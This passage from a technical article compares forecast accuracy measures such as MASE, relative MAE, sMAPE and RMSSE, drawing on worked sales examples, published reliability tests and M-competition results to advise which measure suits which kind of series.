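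Zeros in the data caused some of the failures. In N0472, two consecutive observations had the same value. The naïve forecast then has an error of zero, so any measure that divides by that error is undefined or infinite. Such repeats are common in real data, so the demonstration is good evidence that the older measures often fail. It also shows that an analyst can calculate MASE, but not that MASE identifies the better forecast. It isn't evidence against using RMSE or MAE for a single series.

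Franses (2016) supports MASE on different grounds, showing that it fits the Diebold–Mariano framework for testing equal accuracy, whereas various other measures lack the statistical properties that the test assumes.

MASE divides by a one-step error even when the forecasts cover many more steps, so a value above 1 does not necessarily mean "worse than the naïve forecast", as people tend to read it. For a random walk with normally distributed changes, no method can beat the naïve forecast. If the past record is long, the naïve forecast's own expected MASE is about 1.5 over 4 steps and about 2.4 over 12. A manager who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the 4-step forecasts came from a better method.

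Hewamalage and colleagues describe the remedy of dividing by the naïve forecast's past errors at the same steps. Fewer past errors are available at longer steps. Five months of past sales provide four naïve errors at step 1 but only one at step 4, which is the difference of 18 between the first month and the fifth.

A break at the forecast origin is harder to deal with. The shop's sales were fairly steady until the manufacturer withdrew the product. B's RMSSE of 1.02 could be misread as slightly worse than the naïve forecast, whose own RMSSE over those four months was 6.32. Hewamalage and colleagues show a similar case in which a model's MASE was above 1 although the seasonal naïve forecast had a higher MAE over the test period. Past changes indicate how hard the series used to be to forecast, which may be very different from how hard it is now.

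The divisor can also be too small. If a product sold 100, 100, 101, 100 and 100 units, the average absolute change is 0.5, and an ordinary miss of 10 units becomes a scaled error of 20. In an average over many products, a few series like this can outweigh the rest. If past sales never changed at all, MASE and RMSSE are undefined. This is unusual, but it happens with a spare part that has not sold yet.

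### Relative MAE

Relative MAE divides by the benchmark's MAE over the same future steps:

$$\text{RelMAE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{naïve}}}$$

The naïve forecast of 98 had an MAE of 58.5, so relative MAE is 0.09 for A and 0.13 for B. A value below 1 means that the forecast beat the benchmark, because both were evaluated over the same horizon, including the same break.

An older measure divides each error by the benchmark's error for the same month, then averages the ratios. A's ratios are 10/2, 5/48, 4/88 and 2/96, which average 1.29, so A scores worse than the naïve forecast even though A's errors total 21 units and the naïve forecast's total 234. The naïve forecast was nearly right in the first month, and that month's ratio of 5 pulled the average above 1. Averaging the errors before dividing avoids this.

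Relative MAE still depends on how the benchmark performed. A's 0.09 is so low partly because the naïve forecast of 98 a month was poor, and anyone who knew about the withdrawal could have done far better. If the shop had kept selling exactly 98 a month, the naïve forecast's MAE would have been zero and the ratio undefined or infinite. This can easily happen in a short test on an intermittent series, because the last known value and all the test values may be zero.

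### Why average the ratios geometrically?

Suppose method P has an MAE of 1 on one series and 2 on another, while method Q has 2 and 1. Dividing P's MAE by Q's gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so P appears 25% worse. Dividing Q's by P's gives 2 and 0.5, with the same average, so Q appears 25% worse. The arithmetic mean is biased towards whichever method is the benchmark, because a ratio of 2 raises the average more than a ratio of 0.5 lowers it.

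Davydenko and Fildes showed that MASE has the same bias. For forecasts at a fixed step, it is an arithmetic mean of MAE ratios, weighted by the number of errors in each series. They proposed a weighted geometric mean instead, the average relative MAE:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\text{MAE}_{i,\text{benchmark}}}$$

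Here $n_i$ is the number of errors for series i. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, so P and Q tie whichever is the benchmark. In general, the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the geometric mean of the numerators divided by that of the denominators. The benchmark's errors therefore cancel when two methods are compared, and changing the benchmark cannot change the ranking. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, give this as a reason to prefer geometric averaging.

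The objection to MASE applies mainly when someone compares a score with 1. If they compare two methods instead, MASE divides both methods' errors on each series by the same value, so the benchmark's advantage doesn't favor either method. But these divisors still determine how much weight each series gets, so a different benchmark could reverse the ranking.

One near-perfect result can still dominate a geometric mean. Suppose a method's MAE is 50% higher than the benchmark's on nine series and a thousandth of the benchmark's on the tenth series. If each series has the same number of errors, the method's average relative MAE is 0.72, which appears to be a 28% improvement. Davydenko and Fildes suggest trimming the highest and lowest 5% of the weighted log ratios. This introduces less bias than trimming percentage errors, because the log ratios are distributed more symmetrically.

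The method also needs several errors per series. With only one, each ratio compares two single errors, and the average can favour a method that is usually very close but occasionally far off. In a simulation by Davydenko and Fildes, two methods had errors with the same variance, but one method's errors had heavier tails. That method scored 0.69 relative to the other, although the two were equally good by squared error. In their experiments, the bias became negligible with five or more errors per series.

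The average relative MAE gives a 10% improvement the same weight on a product that sells 5 units a month as on one that sells 50,000, if both have the same number of errors. It is therefore better for comparing forecasting methods than for estimating what a company would save by switching.

### The log ratio

Another approach is to use the logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value:

$$\ell_h = \ln\frac{\hat{y}_{T+h|T}}{y_{T+h}}$$

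The log ratio is 0.69 for a forecast of double the actual value and −0.69 for a forecast of half, so the two are equally bad, as under sMAPE. Unlike sMAPE, the log ratio keeps growing for large errors, reaching 2.3 for a forecast 10 times too high and 4.6 for one 100 times too high. In the example, the root mean square of the log ratios is 0.39 for A and 0.17 for B.

Tofallis recommends replacing MAPE with the log ratio, which avoids MAPE's bias towards low forecasts. Relative accuracy is especially relevant when the scatter in the data grows with their level, as it often does for sales. In simulations of such data, the squared log ratio was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. The simulations multiplied the true value by a random factor, the kind of error that logarithms handle best, so the results are weaker evidence for series whose errors do not grow with their level.

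Tofallis also proved that a model fitted by minimising the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean. For a forecast c, the expected squared difference between ln c and ln Y is lowest when ln c equals the mean of ln Y, so:

$$c = \exp\left(E[\ln Y]\right)$$

For a lognormal quantity, the geometric mean equals the median. For a fair six-sided die, it is 2.99, about 14% below the mean but well above 2, the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE.

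The log ratio is undefined if either the forecast or the actual value is zero, and it doesn't work for negative values either. Some data-science competitions have used a version that adds 1 to both numbers first. If the shop sells nothing in the fourth month, A's forecast of 4 units then scores ln 5, or 1.61. Recording sales in dozens changes this to 0.29, so the score depends on the unit, as it does when a constant is added to MAPE's denominator.

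### Two bounded measures

In *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, Kim and Kim (2016) treat the percentage error as a slope and convert it to an angle, arctan(|e|/|y|). The angle cannot exceed π/2 (about 1.57). When the actual value is zero, however, every non-zero forecast gets that maximum, and the measure is still undefined for a correct forecast.

Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error for time series forecasting*, divide each absolute error by the sum of itself and the benchmark's absolute error, which gives a value between 0 and 1. They average these values to get m, then report m/(1 − m), called UMBRAE, which is 1 if the forecast does about as well as the benchmark. Bounding each value limits how much one very large error can raise the average, which is a drawback if such errors are what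 matter to the user.

### All the measures on forecasts A and B

Lower scores are better throughout. UMBRAE uses the naïve forecast of 98 as its benchmark.

| Measure | A | B | Better score | What it compares each error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 5.25 | 7.75 | A | Nothing |
| RMSE | 6.02 | 11.19 | A | Nothing |
| WAPE | 13.0% | 19.1% | A | Total actual sales |
| MASE | 0.53 | 0.78 | A | Past monthly changes |
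| RMSSE | 0.55 | 1.02 | A | Past monthly changes, squared |
| Relative MAE | 0.09 | 0.13 | A | The naïve forecast's average error |
| UMBRAE | 0.33 | 0.38 | A | The naïve forecast's error that month |
| MAPE | 40.0% | 12.5% | B | Actual sales that month |
| sMAPE | 30.0% | 13.7% | B | The midpoint of actual and forecast that month |
| Log ratio (root mean square) | 0.39 | 0.17 | B | Actual sales that month, as a ratio |
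| Arctangent of APE (average) | 0.34 | 0.12 | B | Actual sales that month, as an angle |

Forecast A was closer by 10 units in the first month and 5 in the second, while forecast B was closer by 3 in the third and 2 in the fourth. In units, A is ahead overall by 15 to 5, and it stays ahead if every error is divided by the same number. As percentages of each month's sales, A's lead is 10 points in each of the first two months, but B's is 30 points in the third and 100 in the fourth.

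UMBRAE also uses a different divisor each month, yet A has the better score because A was closer in the first month. That month accounts for more than 80% of each forecaster's total, because the naïve forecast missed by only 2 units then and by at least 48 in each of the other months.

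## What tests and experts advise

Forecast A scores better on seven of these eleven measures, and B on the other four. Four months of sales of one product are too little data to show which measures are better, so researchers have tested them on large collections of forecasts. They usually check whether a measure ranks forecasting methods in much the same order on different series.

### Armstrong and Collopy's test

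Armstrong and Collopy used 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, and the competition's forecasts for them. They grouped the annual series into five subsamples of 18 and the quarterly series into five of about 20, all with a similar mix of company, industry, macroeconomic and demographic data. In each subsample, they used six error measures to rank the forecasting methods, of which there were 11 for the annual data and 13 for the quarterly data.

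Three of the measures were RMSE, MAPE and the median APE (MdAPE). The others compare a method with the naïve forecast. Percent Better is the share of series on which the method has the smaller error. The relative absolute error is the method's error divided by the naïve forecast's error at the same step. Armstrong and Collopy summarised these ratios with a geometric mean (GMRAE) and a median (MdRAE).

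With a reliable measure, a method that ranks high in one subsample should rank high in the others. Armstrong and Collopy calculated the rank correlation between each pair of subsamples, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The averages were:

| Measure | Annual, 1 ahead | Annual, 6 ahead | Quarterly, 1 ahead | Quarterly, 8 ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
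| RMSE | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| MdAPE | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MAPE | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GMRAE | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| MdRAE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Percent Better | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

For forecasts eight quarters ahead, a method's RMSE rank in one subsample did not help predict its rank in another. But the order of the measures by reliability varied between sets of forecasts. MAPE was about as reliable as Percent Better on the quarterly data, and less reliable than RMSE for forecasts six years ahead.

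Armstrong and Collopy also estimated how many series each measure would need to match Percent Better on 18 annual series, one year ahead. Their answers were 18 for GMRAE, 19 for MdRAE, 49 for MAPE, 55 for MdAPE and 170 for RMSE. These figures are rougher than they look. The calculation multiplies each correlation by the square root of the number of series minus one, but in the standard significance test for a rank correlation, that number is how many items were ranked, which here is the 11 methods. Extra series help by raising the correlation itself. The Spearman–Brown formula, which test designers use to predict how much a longer test improves reliability, gives the required multiple of the original 18 series:

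$$k = \frac{r^*(1-r)}{r\,(1-r^*)}$$

To reach a target r* of 0.82, MAPE (r = 0.49) would need about 85 series and RMSE (r = 0.26) about 233. These numbers are also approximate, because the formula assumes that all series contribute similarly to the score, which is untrue of RMSE. Either way, RMSE needs several times as many series as MAPE.

### Do the measures agree with each other?

When forecasting methods were ranked on one set of 18 annual series, the rank correlation between pairs of error measures averaged only 0.34. For RMSE and MdRAE it was −0.31. With all 90 annual series, the average rose to 0.68 and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE to 0.79. Armstrong and Collopy concluded that the measures capture the same underlying accuracy, which suggests that much of their disagreement on small samples is noise.

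However, agreement between RMSE and MAPE rose only from 0.44 to 0.51. RMSE agreed much better with MdAPE, at 0.82, so a few extreme percentage errors probably explain part of the disagreement between RMSE and MAPE. Adding more series probably won't remove all of it, because RMSE gives most weight to series with large values, while MAPE gives most weight to values that are small compared with their errors.

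Armstrong and Collopy then averaged the six rankings into a consensus. Over the full samples, MAPE had the highest average correlation with the consensus (0.90) and RMSE the lowest (0.62). This is weak evidence against RMSE, because it was the only one of the six measures that depends on units and the only one that squares errors. The other five would dominate the average even if the user cared most about large series or large errors.

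They rated the measures as follows. The first two columns rest on the test results and the other three on their own judgement.

| Measure | Reliability | Agreement with other measures | Protection against outliers | Sensitivity to small improvements | Relevance to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |
| Percent Better | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
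| MAPE | Fair | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| MdAPE | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair |
| GMRAE | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| MdRAE | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |

Percent Better was the most reliable measure, but it ignores the size of errors, so once a method beats the naïve forecast on a series, further improvement there does not change its score. For tuning a single method, Armstrong and Collopy recommended GMRAE, which is sensitive to small improvements. For choosing between methods, they recommended MdRAE with few series and MdAPE with many. They advised against MAPE where large errors are likely, because it is biased towards low forecasts. The table does not cover this bias.

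Their advice concerns comparisons across many series. For a single series, they wrote, the measure should depend more on the decision the forecast supports. They also excluded cases where large errors are the main concern, such as floods or power shortages, and suggested that RMSE might suit these if differences in scale are not a problem. The study did not test sMAPE.

### Adding up errors over the horizon

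Most of the test used errors at a single step. Armstrong and Collopy also summed a method's absolute errors over the whole horizon and divided by the naïve forecast's total, which gives the relative MAE. As they expected, this produced fewer extreme ratios. On the annual data, 2.1% of one-year-ahead ratios and 2.4% of six-year-ahead ratios were below 0.01 or above 10, compared with 0.3% of whole-horizon ratios.

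Armstrong and Collopy concluded that adding up errors across the horizon brought no benefit. They checked how well rankings from the subsamples predicted the full sample's ranking at one step ahead. The average correlation was 0.77 when the subsample rankings also used step 1, and 0.51 when they used the whole horizon. For predicting the ranking at the last step, the whole-horizon ratio did slightly better, 0.69 against 0.65.

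That conclusion depends on their choice to predict the ranking at step 1. Unsurprisingly, errors at step 1 predict that ranking better than errors from all the steps do. A buyer who needs good forecasts for all six years would want to predict the ranking over six years, which they did not test. They also tested only relative errors, so the result may not hold for RMSE, MAPE or sMAPE.

Theil's U2, the squared-error counterpart of relative MAE, is a method's RMSE on a series divided by the naïve forecast's RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy also ranked the methods by U2 and by relative MAE over the whole horizon, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on the annual data and 0.991 on the quarterly data. Squaring the errors therefore made almost no difference to the rankings once each series had its own divisor. This suggests that RMSE was unreliable in the main test mostly because it pooled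 series of very different sizes.

### A similar test on the M5 competition

The M5 competition asked entrants to forecast a retailer's daily sales for 28 days. It had 30,490 series at the most detailed level, where many values are zero, and 42,840 after the organisers added totals at 11 higher levels. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) tested how stable the ranking of the top 50 entries was under several measures, including sMAPE.

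They split the detailed series into two halves, ranked the entries on each half and calculated the rank correlation between the two halves. They repeated this for 76 different splits, and also compared rankings from the first 14 days with rankings from the last 14.

| Measure | Two halves of the series, all levels | First and last 14 days, all levels | First and last 14 days, detailed series only |
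|---|---|---|---|
| WAPE | 0.88 | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| sMAPE | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| MASE | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| RMSSE | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| MAE | 0.64 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| RMSSE weighted by revenue | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.74 |

The last row is the competition's official measure. Among the top five entries, its correlation between the two halves was only 0.29, even though each half had more than 15,000 series before aggregation. The instability came mainly from the weights. In the first two columns, all the measures except MAE weight the 12 levels equally, so the single series for total sales has as much influence as all 30,490 detailed series together. When Hewamalage and colleagues gave every series the same weight, the correlations between halves for WAPE, sMAPE, MASE and RMSSE rose to at least 0.96, but the higher levels then had almost no influence.

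The middle column matters most for multi-step forecasts. Across all levels, the ranking for the first 14 days was almost useless for predicting the ranking for the next 14, so an entry's 28-day score averages two largely unrelated performances. Sales may have changed between the two periods, some methods may be better at short steps and others at long ones, or the rankings may be mostly noise. The data cover only one forecast origin, so they cannot separate these explanations.

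Stability can also be misleading. On the detailed series, sMAPE had a correlation of 1.00 between the two halves. Hewamalage and colleagues then looked for the constant by which to multiply each entry's forecasts to improve its score the most. For sMAPE on the detailed series, that constant was zero for all 50 entrants, so each could have improved their score by replacing their forecasts with zeros, which would be useless to a shop ordering stock.

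### What agreement on the winner leaves open

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues compared the average rankings of methods in a large empirical study and found only small differences between measures, especially within the same family (percentage, relative or scaled). In their guide for data scientists, Hewamalage and colleagues report that in the same study, a wide variety of measures identified the same methods as consistently the best when samples were large, and that fitting a method with one measure but judging it by another had an insignificant effect on its accuracy.

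When one method has smaller errors than another almost everywhere, nearly every measure will show that it is better, given enough series. This fits the rise in agreement from 0.34 to 0.68 in Armstrong and Collopy's test. So an analyst choosing between a good method and a poor one can worry less about which measure to use.

A larger sample doesn't help when two measures reward different forecasts. For rolls of a fair die, a forecast of 3.5 has a lower RMSE than a forecast of 2, but a higher MAPE. A million rolls would only make this difference more certain. If none of the methods in a study deliberately aims low, the results won't show that MAPE rewards doing so.

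The M5 data also show that error measures can rank methods differently even on a large sample. On the full data set, Hewamalage and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between MASE and RMSSE, and 0.89 between MASE and sMAPE. But sMAPE's correlation with the official measure was 0.49, and its correlation with MAE weighted by revenue was 0.01. They caution that the correlations are less reliable because some of the rankings are unstable. Even so, a retailer that cares about revenue would be unwise to choose a method by its average sMAPE.

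Accuracy measures don't show how much a forecasting method is worth, even when they all rank the same method first. Hewamalage and colleagues' guide cites a study of the M5 data by Spiliotis and colleagues, which found that simpler methods could do better than sophisticated machine learning when the goal was to manage stock. A firm that can simulate the orders it would place using each method should compare the resulting costs as well as the forecast errors.

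### Recommendations and their reasons

Fildes's 1992 recommendations were close to Armstrong and Collopy's. According to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Fildes recommended MdAPE and GMRAE, though he called the latter the relative geometric root mean square error. The two names describe the same measure. If r is the ratio of a method's error to the naïve forecast's error, then:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2\right)^{1/(2n)} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}|r_i|\right)^{1/n}$$

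The squares and the root cancel, so a geometric mean treats squared and absolute errors alike.

In 2006, Hyndman and Koehler rejected these recommendations and every measure used in the M and M3 competitions, mainly because the measures can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data. They proposed scaled errors as the standard and called one of them, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), the best available measure. They left rankings and Percent Better out of their comparison because neither shows how large the errors are.

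The disagreement is partly about how to treat cases where a measure becomes infinite or undefined. A relative error is infinite when the naïve forecast is exactly right, so Armstrong and Collopy replaced ratios above 10 with 10 and those below 0.01 with 0.01. This works for an infinite ratio, but not for 0 divided by 0, which occurs when both forecasts are exactly right. Hyndman and Koehler wanted a measure that needs no such adjustment. MASE comes closer, though an analyst still has to handle series that never changed in the past.

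An online forecasting textbook later endorsed MASE. Its *Further reading* page on OTexts calls MASE a "general-purpose" measure and refers readers to the 2006 paper as its source. Hyndman co-wrote both the textbook and the paper, so this is not an independent endorsement.

Hewamalage and colleagues reject the idea of a general-purpose measure. Their guide contains a checklist showing which measures are safe for which kinds of series. These are their verdicts on seven of the measures:

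| Kind of series | RMSE | MAE | MAPE | sMAPE | WAPE | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, well above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Caution | Caution |
| Seasonal | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Caution | Caution |
| Trend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random walk or similar | Yes | Yes | Caution | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing variance | Yes | Yes | Caution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
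| Level shift in the past data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Caution | Caution |
| Level shift at the forecast origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Level shift within the horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Many zeros | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Caution |
| Outliers that should not count | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The warnings about MASE and RMSSE mostly concern the naïve benchmark. When a series swings up and down every period around a steady level, the naïve forecast does badly, so dividing by its errors makes every other method look better than it is. For a seasonal series, the remedy is to divide by the errors of the seasonal naïve forecast instead.

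RMSE fails only on the last row of the checklist, although Armstrong and Collopy rated it the least reliable of their measures. These results are compatible because the checklist covers the features of a series, not differences in scale between series. If all the series have similar scales, Hewamalage and colleagues consider RMSE and MAE the best options. If the scales differ, they suggest ranking the methods by RMSE or MAE on each series and averaging the ranks. They admit that a method that is slightly better on most series but far worse on one would win, the kind of result Hyndman and Koehler wanted to avoid.

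The checklist rules out MAPE for seasonal series because it gives too little weight to errors at the peaks. sMAPE has the same flaw, so the checklist rates it too favorably for these series. For the toy shop, the forecast that missed December by 300 toys has an sMAPE of less than 3%, while the one that missed each quiet month by 5 toys has an sMAPE of about 9%. The order is the same under MAPE.

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking forecasts with several measures but choosing one as the main measure, because no forecast can be optimal for all of them. This is a sensible compromise between Fildes and Goodwin's advice to use several measures and Kolassa's objection to judging one forecast by measures that reward different things. The secondary measures can reveal mistakes, such as forecasts that are all zero, without affecting the ranking.

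### What the M-competitions used

The main measure changed with almost every competition.

| Competition | Main measures | Chief problem |
|---|---|---|
| M (1982) | MAPE, with MSE and others | MAPE favours low forecasts; a few large series dominated MSE |
| M3 (2000) | sMAPE, median sAPE, MdRAE | sMAPE had competing formulas; MdRAE can be undefined |
| M4 (2018) | sMAPE and MASE | sMAPE remained; MASE divides by a one-step error |
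| M5 (2020) | RMSSE weighted by revenue | Unstable rankings |

Early competitions used sMAPE heavily because it gives the same score when the forecast and the actual value are swapped. Cerqueira and colleagues report that M4, which had 100,000 series, used both sMAPE and MASE. Many of M5's series were intermittent, which made RMSSE a safer choice than MASE.

M4 largely rewarded forecasts of the median and M5 forecasts of the mean, so an entrant who reused a successful M4 approach in M5 would have forecast too low for any series with a long tail of high sales.

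M5 weighted series by revenue, which reflected what matters to a retailer but made the rankings less stable. The entries that finished second and fifth had multiplied their forecasts by constants to improve their scores, which has more effect at the higher levels of aggregation. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that the exact order of the entries is unreliable, but that broad findings, such as the success of methods based on decision trees, probably hold. They also looked for a compromise using only the top and bottom levels. Giving total sales 5% of the weight kept most of the stability for the top 50 entries, but that one series still counted about 1,500 times as much as an average bottom-level series.

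### Recent comparisons of forecasting models

sMAPE is still common in research. In 2025, Cerqueira and colleagues described the typical evaluation as an average of sMAPE, or a similar measure, over all the steps and series. Nicolaou and colleagues' 2026 study of phone and wearable data reported sMAPE along with RMSE.

Cerqueira and colleagues kept the overall average but added two other summaries. Expected shortfall, borrowed from finance, is a method's average error on the series where it did worst, such as the worst 5%. The win rate is the share of series on which one method beats another. The neural network NHITS had the lowest sMAPE overall but performed worse on anomalies in the data than the older methods ETS and Theta. A firm harmed most by occasional terrible forecasts would learn more from the expected shortfall than from the average.

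A model intended for many uses needs testing on several data sets, and the analyst must then decide how to combine the results. Averaging over all the series gives a data set with 50,000 series 500 times the weight of one with 100. Averaging one score per data set avoids this, but the kind of average still matters. Suppose the WAPEs of two models are:

| Model | Easy data set | Hard data set | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
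|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 80% | 42.5% | 20.0% |
| Q | 10% | 70% | 40.0% | 26.5% |

Q has the lower arithmetic mean error because its 10-point lead on the hard data set exceeds P's 5-point lead on the easy one. P has the lower geometric mean because its error is half of Q's on the easy data set, while Q's error is only an eighth lower than P's on the hard one. As with average relative MAE, the choice of benchmark cannot change a ranking by geometric mean, so the geometric mean is safer for judging which model improves more on a benchmark in proportional terms. The arithmetic mean suits a user who expects both kinds of data equally often and for whom every percentage point of error matters equally.

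### Choosing a measure

The table below combines the test results with the experts' advice. "Disputed" marks the answers on which the experts disagree.

| Situation | RMSE | MAPE | sMAPE | If none fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One series, positive and well above zero | Yes | Yes, if proportional errors matter | Yes, but it adds little | – |
| Many series with different units or sizes | No, if pooled | Disputed | Disputed | MASE, RMSSE or average relative MAE |
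| Many zeros | Yes | No | No | RMSSE across series |
| Negative values, or an arbitrary zero | Yes | No | No | MASE or RMSSE across series |
| The user needs the mean | Yes | No | No | RMSSE across series |
| The user needs the median | No | No | Only in special cases | MAE; MASE across series |
| Strong trend within the horizon | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Errors reported by step |
| Errors at seasonal peaks matter most | Yes | No | Disputed | WAPE |
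| Large errors matter most | Yes | No | No | RMSSE across series |
| Outliers are accidents and should not count | No | No | Disputed | MAE, or a median |

Several rows usually apply at once, and a "no" in any of them rules a measure out. For example, a wholesaler with 5,000 spare parts has series of different sizes with many zeros, and needs to forecast the mean to plan a year's purchases. The zeros rule out MAPE and sMAPE, and the different sizes rule out pooled RMSE, which leaves RMSSE. Parts that have never sold need separate treatment because their RMSSE divisor is zero.

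Experts disagree most about how to measure accuracy across many series of different sizes. Armstrong and Collopy recommend the median percentage error, or the median relative error if there are few series. Hyndman and Koehler recommend MASE, Davydenko and Fildes the average relative MAE, and Tofallis the log of the forecast divided by the actual value. When all values are well above zero and the sample is large, the choice of measure probably won't change which method ranks first. The percentage measures and the log ratio are the riskiest of these when some values are close to zero.

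For a series with a strong trend, experts disagree about what to divide the error by. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi argue that the divisor should change with the level of the series at each step, as it does in MAPE and sMAPE. MASE instead uses one divisor for the whole horizon, so it counts an error of 80 units the same whether monthly sales are 800 or 100. A factory with a fixed cost per missing unit should prefer the single divisor, while an investor who thinks in rates of return should prefer the changing one.

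Hewamalage and colleagues approve of sMAPE for data with outliers because no error can exceed 200%, though that limit also hides how bad a forecast was. MAE has no such limit and is easier to explain, but outliers still raise it, so a median is safer if they are very large.

Evidence from large tests helps least when forecasting a single series. *On the Disagreement of Forecasting Model Selection Criteria* compares ways of choosing between exponential smoothing models on a large set of real series, and argues that analysts should choose a criterion using evidence from their own data and application. An analyst with enough history can do this by moving the forecast origin through past data, choosing a method with each candidate measure, and checking which choice would have led to the lowest costs in the periods that followed.
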